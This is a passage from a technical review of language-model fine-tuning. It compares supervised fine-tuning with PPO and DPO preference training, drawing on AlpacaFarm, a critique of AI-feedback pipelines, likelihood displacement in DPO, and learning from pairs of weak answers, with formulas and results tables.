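More recent sources support the general finding that diversity falls, but they make it harder to attribute the fall to PPO. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier research, including studies from 2025, and describes a consistent fall in diversity after reinforcement learning on preferences, compared with SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* notes that SFT can narrow a model's output too. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a controlled series of models through each training step and measured both the spread of their next-token predictions and the variety of their finished answers. SFT and reward-based training affected these two measures differently, so how much of the lost diversity is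 attributed to each stage depends on which one a study measures.

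## Simulated feedback: AlpacaFarm and the source of the demonstrations

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford a supervised baseline that used as much human effort as their PPO models, and cost limits most comparisons of this kind. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reduced the cost by replacing most human labelers with language models, which made it possible to run many methods from one SFT model. In its results, SFT accounts for about three quarters of the improvement from the base model to the PPO model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questioned the remaining quarter, the gain from PPO, because it found that a preference stage added little when a strong model had written the demonstrations.

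### How AlpacaFarm works

The base model is LLaMA 7B. The data come from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers generated by a language model. Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 of them into four parts and left the rest for later use:

- 10,000 demonstrations for SFT
- 10,000 instructions for preference pairs
- 20,000 instructions without answers, for methods such as PPO that only need prompts
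- 2,000 examples for development and tuning

The SFT model wrote both answers in every preference pair. All the preference methods started from that model and used the same pairs, but PPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, unlike DPO, also used the 20,000 unlabelled instructions as prompts.

Thirteen simulated annotators label the pairs. Each is a prompt given to an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use the older text-davinci-003. The prompts differ in wording, format and number of worked examples, and two explicitly ask for long or short answers. A program then flips 25% of the training labels at random. A thousand labels cost about $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks).

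The same annotators, without the random flips, also judge the finished models. They compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, so a 50% win rate means the model does as well as text-davinci-003.

### Why the training labels need noise

AlpacaFarm deliberately corrupts a quarter of the simulated labels to imitate human annotators. This seems a strange way to do it, because without the corruption the simulated annotators already agreed with the majority of three humans 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). One GPT-4 prompt alone reached 68%.

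People disagree with each other and with themselves. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single label differed from the majority of three others. This happened 35% of the time for people but only 10% of the time for a single GPT-4 prompt. The rate was 26% for the thirteen simulated annotators together, and 43% after some of their labels were randomly flipped.

This variability changed the results of training. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as PPO ran for longer or best-of-n chose from more answers, a pattern called over-optimisation. The noisy simulated labels reproduced the fall, but the labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. Anyone relying on the single-prompt labels would have concluded, contrary to the results from human labels, that best-of-1024 was much better than PPO and that more optimisation was safe.

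A separate experiment with best-of-n showed that the random label flips caused most of the effect. With thirteen annotators and no flips, win rates kept rising as the number of samples increased. AlpacaFarm tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest at which win rates fell as samples increased.

Some arithmetic shows how flips weaken the reward model. If annotators prefer one answer with probability $p$, then after the flips the label favours that answer with probability

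$$p' = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

The noise does not change which answer the annotators favour on average, but it turns a 90% preference into a 70% preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the corresponding reward difference shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, and even a unanimous preference gives a difference of only 1.1. With the same 10,000 pairs, the reward model therefore has a weaker signal to learn from and makes more mistakes. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers, or running PPO for a long time, then tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

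### The check against people

To test the simulation, Dubois and colleagues repeated much of the study with human labels and human judges. They selected 16 crowdworkers and paid about $3,000 for labels on the 10,000 pairs, plus $242 per model for judging.

The simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes models such as GPT-4 and the base LLaMA, which almost any judge would put at opposite ends. Among only the models the team trained, the correlation was 0.94. The published results list six of these, and the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, the SFT models trained on 10,000 and 52,000 demonstrations. This is good agreement, but the sample is small and excludes DPO, which has no human score.

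The table's simulated column gives results for models trained and judged with simulated feedback. The human column gives results for models judged by people and, where the method uses labels, trained on human labels.

| Method | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, LLaMA 7B | 11.3 ± 1.1 | 6.5 ± 0.9 |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 44.3 ± 1.7 |
| SFT on all 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 ± 1.7 | 40.7 ± 1.7 |
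| Continued SFT on chosen answers | 36.6 ± 1.7 | 37.9 ± 1.7 |
| SFT on both answers, each marked as good or bad | 32.4 ± 1.6 | not tested |
| Quark, which repeatedly trains on the best-scored samples | 35.6 ± 1.7 | not tested |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 41.9 ± 1.7 | 45.7 ± 1.7 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 ± 1.7 | 50.7 ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 46.8 ± 1.7 | not tested |
| PPO | 46.8 ± 1.8 | 55.1 ± 1.7 |

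### How much each stage contributed

With human judges, the win rate rose by 48.6 points from the base model to the PPO model, and SFT accounted for 37.8 of those points, or 78%. In simulation, its share was 72%. The share depends on the scale, and in log-odds, which the Bradley-Terry model uses, SFT accounts for 85% of the gain with human judges. AlpacaFarm did not run PPO directly on the base model, so these shares apply only to SFT followed by PPO.

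SFT's large gain came from the first 10,000 demonstrations. With all 52,000, the win rate was 2.5 points higher with simulated judges but 3.6 points lower with human judges, so the extra demonstrations did not clearly help. The larger SFT set includes answers to the same instructions that PPO used as prompts, so PPO's advantage cannot simply come from training on more instructions.

The errors in the table are roughly one standard error for 805 prompts. PPO's lead of 10.8 points over SFT is clear, at about 4.5 times its standard error. Its lead of 4.4 points over best-of-1024 is much less certain, with a standard error of about 2.5 and a 95% interval from −0.5 to 9.3. This calculation treats the two results as independent, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise. In simulation, PPO led best-of-1024 by only 1.8 points.

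The human results lean towards PPO but don't establish that it beats best-of-n. Best-of-n worked about as well with 16 answers as with 1,024, but the model still has to write 16 answers to every request. PPO instead requires training, and it reached its best result in less than two hours on eight GPUs.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is meant to get the same benefit by training on the best-of-16 answers. Human judges rated it only 1.4 points above SFT, well within the error. Dubois and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex algorithms such as PPO may be worthwhile. But they ran only one round of sampling and training in the main comparison, so the result is weak evidence about repeated rounds.

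In the experiments with people, continued SFT on the chosen answers scored 6.4 points below the SFT model, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors. Each chosen answer was only the better of two samples from the SFT model itself. Marking each answer as good or bad before training did no better in simulation. Dubois and colleagues suggest, based on these two failures, that a separate reward model may be important.

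Their DPO result does not fit that explanation. DPO has no separate reward model and did not use the extra 20,000 prompts, yet it matched PPO at 46.8% in simulation, ten points above continued SFT on the chosen answers. However, the errors are compatible with an actual gap of nearly 5 points between DPO and PPO in either direction, and only simulated judges compared the two methods.

### Longer answers, and a gain that people did not see

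PPO made the answers much longer. AlpacaFarm reports an average of 278 characters for the SFT model, and its appendix lists 637.7 characters for a PPO model after 20 steps on simulated labels. The PPO model trained on human labels for 40 steps averaged 683 characters, about two and a half times the SFT model's length. The paper's main text gives the 637 figure in tokens, which is a mistake, since the models could not write more than 300 tokens.

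Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, so length probably contributed to PPO's win rate. Length alone did not ensure a high win rate, however. The untrained LLaMA averaged 950 characters and won only 6.5% of its comparisons, and the model given continued SFT on chosen answers produced longer text than the original SFT model but did worse.

The extra text was not always accurate. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model answered in one short sentence that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human labels wrote a paragraph of history that described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor. The PPO model trained on simulated labels wrote that the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived in the area around 2300 BC. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether their preference methods improved the models' knowledge or faithfulness.

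They also tested whether a model trained entirely on simulated labels would please people:

| Model | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55 |
| Best-of-16 with a reward model trained on human labels | 51 |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
| SFT | 44 |
| PPO on the noisy simulated labels | 43 |

In simulation, PPO had gained ten points over SFT. When people judged the outputs, the best PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels was no better than SFT. The GPT-4 labels, which had given misleading results about over-optimisation, produced a better model. Noise can't be the full explanation, because human labels are noisy too and produced the best model. The reward model also has to learn what people prefer.

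AlpacaFarm is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how large their gains are. This limitation matters for the tie between DPO and PPO, which nobody checked with human labels or human judges.

### Who wrote the demonstrations?

In AlpacaFarm, SFT used the Alpaca demonstrations, which GPT-3.5 models had written, while the simulated preference labels came partly from the stronger GPT-4. Only the preference stage could benefit from GPT-4's judgements, so some of the gain from that stage may reflect a better source of information. SFT might have made similar progress with GPT-4's answers as demonstrations.

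Sharma and colleagues tested this possibility. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users. The dataset already contained answers from GPT-3.5, and the team generated new answers to the same prompts with GPT-4 and with Claude. They fine-tuned several base models, including Llama 7B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek.

For the preference recipe, the team used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the other 90% for DPO. Each DPO pair had one answer from the model that had written the demonstrations and one from the newly trained SFT model, and GPT-4 chose between them. Pairs with two answers from the SFT model are more common but gave worse results, so the team chose this design, which favoured the preference stage. The SFT-only recipes used demonstrations for all the prompts.

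GPT-4 also judged the finished models, using the same judging instructions as for the training labels. The test was AlpacaEval, which again uses text-davinci-003 for comparison and covers 805 instructions.

| Demonstrations | Preference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The usual SFT baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Often more than 10 points above the baseline |
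| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 demonstrations with GPT-4 labels, for every base model |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no gain over SFT on GPT-4's answers |

In the third recipe, using a better writer for the demonstrations was enough to match or exceed the gain from preference training. Without that recipe, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence for preference training. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 as the writer, the source of labels and the judge.

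The later conference version of the paper adds a comparison with PPO on Mistral 7B. Sharma and colleagues report that, after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, DPO with GPT-4 labels raised the win rate by 14.4 points and PPO raised it by at most 3.4. SFT on GPT-4's answers raised it by about 20 points.

The PPO figure deserves less weight than the other two. To save computation, the team used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They tried five combinations of learning rate and KL penalty, with results ranging from −0.9 to +3.4 points, and suggest that their limited computing budget may explain the weak result. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, PPO gained about ten points over its SFT model.

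### Why better demonstrations might be enough

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a toy problem with 100 possible answers. A strong teacher mostly gives answers around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student gives answers around the 40th. SFT trains the student on 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The preference method uses 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, labeled using the true reward. It fits a reward model to those pairs, then applies the ideal solution that DPO and PPO share, with $\beta = 0.1$.

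SFT reached the higher average reward, although its answers varied more. The student rarely gave very good answers, so the pairs contained little information about them and the learned reward was unreliable for them. A smaller $\beta$ could help in theory, but it would also increase the effect of errors in the reward model. If the student had sampled some answers above the 80th percentile, the preference method could have surpassed the teacher.

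This explains how imitation can do better, but it doesn't fully fit the language model experiments, where one answer in every pair came from the stronger teacher. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, the pairs also contained GPT-4's answers, and DPO still added almost nothing. One possible reason is that GPT-4 usually ranked its own answers above the student's. The labels would then mostly repeat the lesson of the demonstrations, which was to write more like GPT-4.

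The base model also mattered. Preference training with GPT-4 labels helped Llama 7B much less than the other models, so the team swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Llama scored 45.0% when trained on pairs of its own answers and 47.6% on Mistral's. Mistral scored 71.1% on its own and 68.5% on Llama's. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the swap made no clear difference to either model. With either dataset, Mistral scored more than 20 points higher than Llama. Poor samples from Llama were evidently not the main reason for its small improvement.

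### How far the criticism reaches

The experiment matched base models and prompts, but it gave the methods very different amounts of information. A GPT-4 demonstration can contain hundreds of tokens for the student to imitate, while a preference label only identifies the better of two answers. The results therefore show a team with access to GPT-4 how best to use it, but they don't show that SFT learns more than DPO from the same data.

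Cost is also a reason to choose demonstrations in that practical decision. GPT-4 has to process the prompt and two complete answers to label a pair, and Sharma and colleagues note that this can cost more than writing one new answer. With human annotators, labelling a pair usually costs less than writing an answer.

The choice of judge is a more serious problem. Sharma and colleagues expected that using GPT-4 for both labels and judging would favour the preference stage, because that stage trains the model on the judge's own preferences. But it also favours SFT on GPT-4's answers, because a student that imitates GPT-4 will write more like GPT-4, and Dubois and colleagues had found that simulated annotators tend to prefer text from the model they run on. The Claude experiments have the same overlap. Without human judges, we cannot tell how much of SFT's advantage comes from style.

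The team also tuned SFT more than DPO, trying three learning rates for SFT but using one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for DPO on all models. A wider search might have improved the DPO results, though only a large improvement would reverse the Mistral result.

OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4, so a model that imitates GPT-4's answers can gain some of the benefits of reward-based training indirectly. The advice to use better demonstrations still holds, but the success of the winning recipe is weaker evidence that reward-based training is unnecessary, because the teacher was itself trained that way.

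In the abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from the preference stage "virtually entirely" to the weaker model that wrote the demonstrations. In the discussion, they more cautiously make a "limited claim" that simply replacing people with AI in the RLHF recipe may give worse results than using the same AI to write demonstrations. They don't extend this claim to human feedback, where InstructGPT had shown a clear gain. People asked to write thousands of answers may write short or careless ones but still recognise a better answer.

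*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, a 2025 review, describes the result as evidence that gains from AI feedback may come from better data rather than from reinforcement learning itself. That is a reasonable reading of the experiments with GPT-3.5 demonstrations, but it does not settle whether preference training can also help when no stronger model provides the labels.

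### Gains without a stronger labeler

There is now good evidence that it can. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) trained reward models on labels from an off-the-shelf language model and obtained results comparable to those from human labels on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the method also beat SFT when the labelling model was the same size as the model being trained. This only partly answers Sharma and colleagues, whose argument concerns the gap between the labelling model and the writer of the demonstrations, because a labelling model no larger than the one being trained can still have better judgement than the demonstrations reflect.

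*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) relied even less on a strong model. A weak language model first learned from a labelled set and then provided preferences for a larger unlabelled one. The paper argues that the most capable models do not necessarily give much better feedback.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give a more direct counterexample in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They matched the open Tülu 3 model using pairs of answers from two small models, without a strong labeler. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) improved two 8-billion-parameter models with pairs written by models of 4 and 1.7 billion parameters, while SFT on the chosen answers made the same models worse. In these cases, preference training cannot have passed on a much stronger judge's knowledge. It can therefore work without a mismatch between the writer and the labeler, though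 such a mismatch can inflate the measured gain.

### Does a better supervised start leave less to gain?

Preference training might add little when the demonstrations are strong, even if it can help on its own. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tested carefully curated demonstrations with and without curated preference pairs. Assessors preferred the model trained on both in 28.0% of direct comparisons with the SFT-only model, with ties and cases where both models failed counted separately. They preferred it more often than the SFT-only model, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' result, and also with a modest real gain that the evaluation was too small to detect.

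*Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, compared two teachers for a smaller model's SFT stage. Both were versions of the same larger model, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT and preference training. The preference-tuned teacher always gave substantially better results, and the advantage remained after the student had its own preference training.

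The student with the weaker teacher did not catch up after the preference stage, which suggests that good demonstrations and preference training are only partly interchangeable, at least in Mistral's recipe. The result also supports the idea that a student can gain some of the benefits of its teacher's preference training through imitation alone.

How the model learns from the demonstrations can matter too. *PriFT* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning stage to SFT models trained in different ways, focusing mainly on reasoning. Ordinary SFT produced a weaker starting model that then gained a lot. A variant called DFT, which reweights the tokens in the training examples as training proceeds, produced a stronger starting model that gained less, especially when the test allowed 16 attempts at each problem. So far this looks like a simple trade-off in which a stronger starting model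 has less room to improve.

But the paper's proposed method gave a strong start and still left room for reinforcement learning to improve the model. The paper links this to the variety of the model's answers, which its method preserved better than DFT did. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the model sometimes produces, as in the toy problem of Sharma and colleagues. A high score after SFT therefore doesn't fully predict how much a later stage will add.

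### Choosing who writes the demonstrations

*WorkFactory* (2026) confirms that the source of the demonstrations can make a large difference. It trained the same base model on the same 30,000 professional tasks, with solutions written by either GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a benchmark of professional work, the base model had an Elo rating of 879, where a higher rating means more wins against other models. Training raised the rating to 1483 with GLM's solutions and 1248 with DeepSeek's. Under the standard Elo formula, this 235-point gap means the GLM-trained model would be expected to beat the DeepSeek-trained one about 79% of the time. Both were trained with SFT alone, so a preference method could look much better or worse depending on which one served as the baseline.

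*When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared 30 teacher models across six students and six tasks, and found that the strongest teacher may not give a particular student the best training data, even when all the answers are correct. Choosing answers that the current student could learn from more easily worked better than choosing them by the teacher's strength. The experiments mainly used students with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

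This makes a fair supervised baseline for comparing SFT with preference methods harder to build than Sharma and colleagues' experiment suggests. They removed an obvious disadvantage for SFT by replacing GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's, but answers from another strong source, or a mixture of several, might have raised the SFT score further.

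## What the rejected answer adds: SFT on chosen answers against DPO

The most direct way to measure what the rejected answer adds is to train one model on the chosen answers alone and another on the full pairs with DPO. In these experiments, DPO usually produces the better model, and it can help even where fine-tuning on the chosen answers makes the model worse. DPO training often makes even the chosen answers less likely.

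### How the chosen answer can lose probability

Write $m = \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)$ for the margin between the two log-ratios. For each pair, DPO moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Inside the brackets, the gradient for the chosen answer is the ordinary SFT update. The gradient for the rejected answer has a minus sign, which makes it an SFT update in reverse. The weight in front of the brackets shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.05 at the start of training and 0.033 once the margin reaches 7. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

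Take again the two summaries with starting log-probabilities of −40 (chosen) and −38 (rejected), and suppose that training moves them to −41 and −46:

$$0.1\times\big[(-41+40) - (-46+38)\big] = 0.1\times(-1+8) = 0.7, \qquad -\log\sigma(0.7) = 0.403$$

The DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.403, although the model is only 37% as likely to write the chosen summary as it was before. Probability has moved from the chosen and rejected summaries to other summaries, and the DPO loss doesn't measure how good those are.

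The chosen answer can fall because both answers depend on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step of size $\eta$, which here includes the weight, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)\ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \eta\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)\ \text{(rejected)}$$

The margin grows by $\eta\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen answer becomes less likely. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the angle between them is 45 degrees, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by $-0.41\eta$ and the rejected answer's by $-2.59\eta$.

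Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. They derive a similar condition from the model's internal representations of the two answers, and conclude that the chosen answer tends to lose more probability when the two are more alike. Datasets built from rankings add another cause, because the same answer can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises an answer's probability when it wins more often than the model's current log-ratios imply, and lowers it when it wins less often.

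In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to the KL penalty, which depends on the ratio $t$ between an answer's new probability and its reference probability through the term $t\log t$. Over all possible answers, the penalty is lowest when every ratio is 1, because the probabilities must sum to one. But DPO trains only on stored answers, and its loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only those answers. Without the constraint from the other answers, $t\log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues prove that in this version of the problem, every stored answer ends with at most this fraction of its reference probability, provided some answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward.

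### When the fall does harm

Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to answers that are just as good. Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the model moved away from "Never" by shifting probability to "Yes", the opposite of both answers.

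A more practical experiment used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The chosen answers were refusals, yet the model's refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers were most similar in the model's own representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers to the loss was less effective.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found the fall in likelihood on test data as well as training data, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. Adding an SFT term can keep the chosen answer's likelihood from falling, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a flat chosen reward in runs that include one. The matched experiments give some evidence on whether the term also improves the answers.

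### The same data, with and without the rejected answers

In their summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues started from one SFT model and trained it either with DPO or with Preferred-FT, a control that continues SFT on the chosen answers. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons, and Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the original SFT model. In a smaller check, human judges compared summaries from DPO and from the original SFT model with those of a PPO model. DPO won 58% of its comparisons and the SFT model won 43%.

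Preferred-FT probably had little to learn from, because the summaries in the pairs came from a model trained in much the same way as the starting model. The better summary in a pair was therefore rarely much better than what the starting model could already write. The same limit may explain why continued SFT on chosen answers failed in AlpacaFarm.

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model, so they trained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers and started DPO from the resulting model. DPO's answers beat the chosen answers in the test set, which no other method using similar compute achieved. But DPO had an additional training stage, so the comparison with SFT is less clean than in summarisation.

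*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) reports the same kind of test on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Both SFT and preference training used UltraFeedback, so no other instruction data entered the comparison. The tests also included ORPO, which scores an answer by its odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and needs no reference model. ORPO was originally designed to train on an SFT loss and a preference loss together. Both benchmarks report how often a judge model preferred the answers, and the first corrects for length.

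| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference loss | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference loss with an SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Both ORPO losses together, from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |

UltraFeedback's chosen answers often come from much stronger models, so SFT had more to gain from imitating them than from imitating the Reddit summaries. SFT alone still scored less than a third as high as SFT followed by DPO. The SFT model made only one pass over the data. A second pass might have helped a little, but the Preferred-FT result gives no reason to expect much.

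The ORPO rows also show that removing the SFT term from the second stage nearly doubled the score. The best combined runs from the base model used the largest preference-loss weight the team tried, so a lighter SFT term might do less damage. On this dataset, though, keeping an SFT term on the chosen answers clearly gave up some of the benefit of comparing them with the rejected ones.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* separates the chosen and rejected halves of DPO's update within a single run. The researchers collected the final model's answers to new prompts, then used gradients at earlier checkpoints to estimate whether each half moved the model towards or away from those answers. On prompts similar to the training data, the chosen half accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers, and the rejected half had no clear effect in that direction.

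On prompts from a different dataset, the two halves changed roles during training. At first the chosen half moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected half moved it away, but later the rejected half moved it towards them. This happened with both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the paper suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than SFT. However, the method measures movement towards the answers the model eventually gave, which may not be good ones, so the change is only a possible explanation of DPO's advantage.

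### Learning from two weak answers

SFT and DPO should differ most when the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues tested this by keeping only the UltraFeedback answers from models clearly weaker than Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on the same pairs |
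|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The gains from DPO are small, but SFT on the same chosen answers lowered the larger model's score by almost eight points. To explain the contrast, Geng and colleagues propose the "delta learning hypothesis" that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta), even when both are worse than its own.

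In a deliberately simple experiment that shows the mechanism, answers with more bold section headings counted as better. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

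SFT pulled the model towards three headings, as imitation should. DPO trained the model to favour more headings, and it kept adding them until almost every word was a heading. The pairs gave the model a direction but no stopping point. This is useful when the direction is "more accurate", but it can be a serious problem when the chosen answers also happen to be longer or more heavily formatted.

The effect also appears when the answers differ in general quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. SFT on the larger model's own answers lowered its benchmark average by 1.2 points. DPO with those answers as the chosen ones raised the average by 0.4 points, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it by 0.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the reversed run makes it unlikely that DPO would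 have raised the average regardless of which answers were chosen.

The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.6 and its two teachers have 0.3 and 0.1, which correspond to accuracies of about 70%, 60% and 53%. Moving the student towards the better teacher alone can make it worse. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the better one gives a vector whose component along the correct direction is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so it points partly in the correct direction. The teachers' remaining errors do little damage as long as they are unrelated to the student's, which is usually the case in a high-dimensional space. But training must stop at a suitable time, because the student eventually begins to learn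 those errors too.

At full scale, the team started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. DPO raised this to 63.4 using pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. The original Tülu 3 preference data, built with much stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements, gave 63.0. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the starting one, and even SFT on answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained less than DPO did with the 3-billion-parameter model's chosen answers. That last comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT, because the starting model had already been through SFT on strong answers.

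DPO sometimes made the student model worse even when the chosen answers were better than the rejected ones. This happened when the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers came from models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The log-probabilities of both answers fell during these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the student's own that making them less likely suppressed good behaviour. If so, displacement is most dangerous when the rejected answers are themselves good.

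### Following the text or following memory

Language models sometimes ignore evidence in the prompt that contradicts what they remember. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) compared ways to correct this, mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They selected 1,089 questions that the model answered correctly from memory, then put a text containing a different answer in each prompt. The score is how often the model gave the text's answer, as a share of the cases where it gave either that answer or the remembered one.

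| Training | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | .558 | |
| GRPO, five variants | .563 to .595 | +.004 to +.036 |
| SFT without contradictory texts (control) | .583 | +.025 |
| SFT with a mixture of text types | .602 | +.044 |
| SFT mostly on contradictory texts | .620 | +.062 |
| DPO | .646 | +.087 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions also helped somewhat, so only part of the .062 gain came from the contradictory texts. SFT on those texts gained .044 more on average than the control run with the same random seed, with a 95% interval from .034 to .055.

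DPO did best, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rejected answer. DPO made three passes over 4,500 pairs, while SFT made two passes over 1,500 examples. Gupta and Gupta say that they compare whole recipes. DPO beat the best SFT run by about .03 averaged over four seeds, and the additional data could account for some or all of that lead.

The difference looks much larger on ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied the DPO pairs, where DPO raised the score from .586 to .964. Four other models from three families made similar gains. SFT with the mixture of text types reached .904 on ConFiQA without training on its pairs, although that score is based on only 52 questions. DPO also lowered accuracy for some models on HotpotQA, an ordinary question-answering test. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from .566 to .536, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one did not change.

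GRPO gained little, even though its training reward rose from .442 to .563 in the basic variant. That reward was the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on ordinary questions. The starting model rarely sampled the text's answer during training, which left GRPO little to reinforce. DPO and SFT avoid this problem because the stored data supply the answer.

But rare samples cannot be the whole explanation. Gupta and Gupta first used SFT to make the text's answer appear more often, then ran the same GRPO recipe, which added only .001. Only one variant directly rewarded following a contradictory text, and it gained .008 in a single run. The experiment therefore shows little about what GRPO could achieve with a different reward or starting model.

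The successful methods seem to have strengthened an ability the model already had. The researchers found a direction in the untrained model's activations that separated following the text from following memory. Subtracting this direction from the trained models removed most of the gain from DPO and nearly all of the gain from SFT. Adding it to the untrained model produced 35% of DPO's gain.

### When experts have already written the chosen answers

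For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, seven scholars spent about a year writing and checking answers in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. This work produced 2,782 demonstrations and 5,386 preference pairs. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the chosen answer and a model wrote the rejected one. Since the demonstrations and the pairs came from the same curation work, the pairs mainly added examples of what to avoid.

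The researchers mixed this material into a much larger general training set for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model they call "SFT-Only" still went through DPO on about 190,000 general pairs. Both models had learned from rejected answers on other subjects, so the comparison measures what the experts' pairs added.

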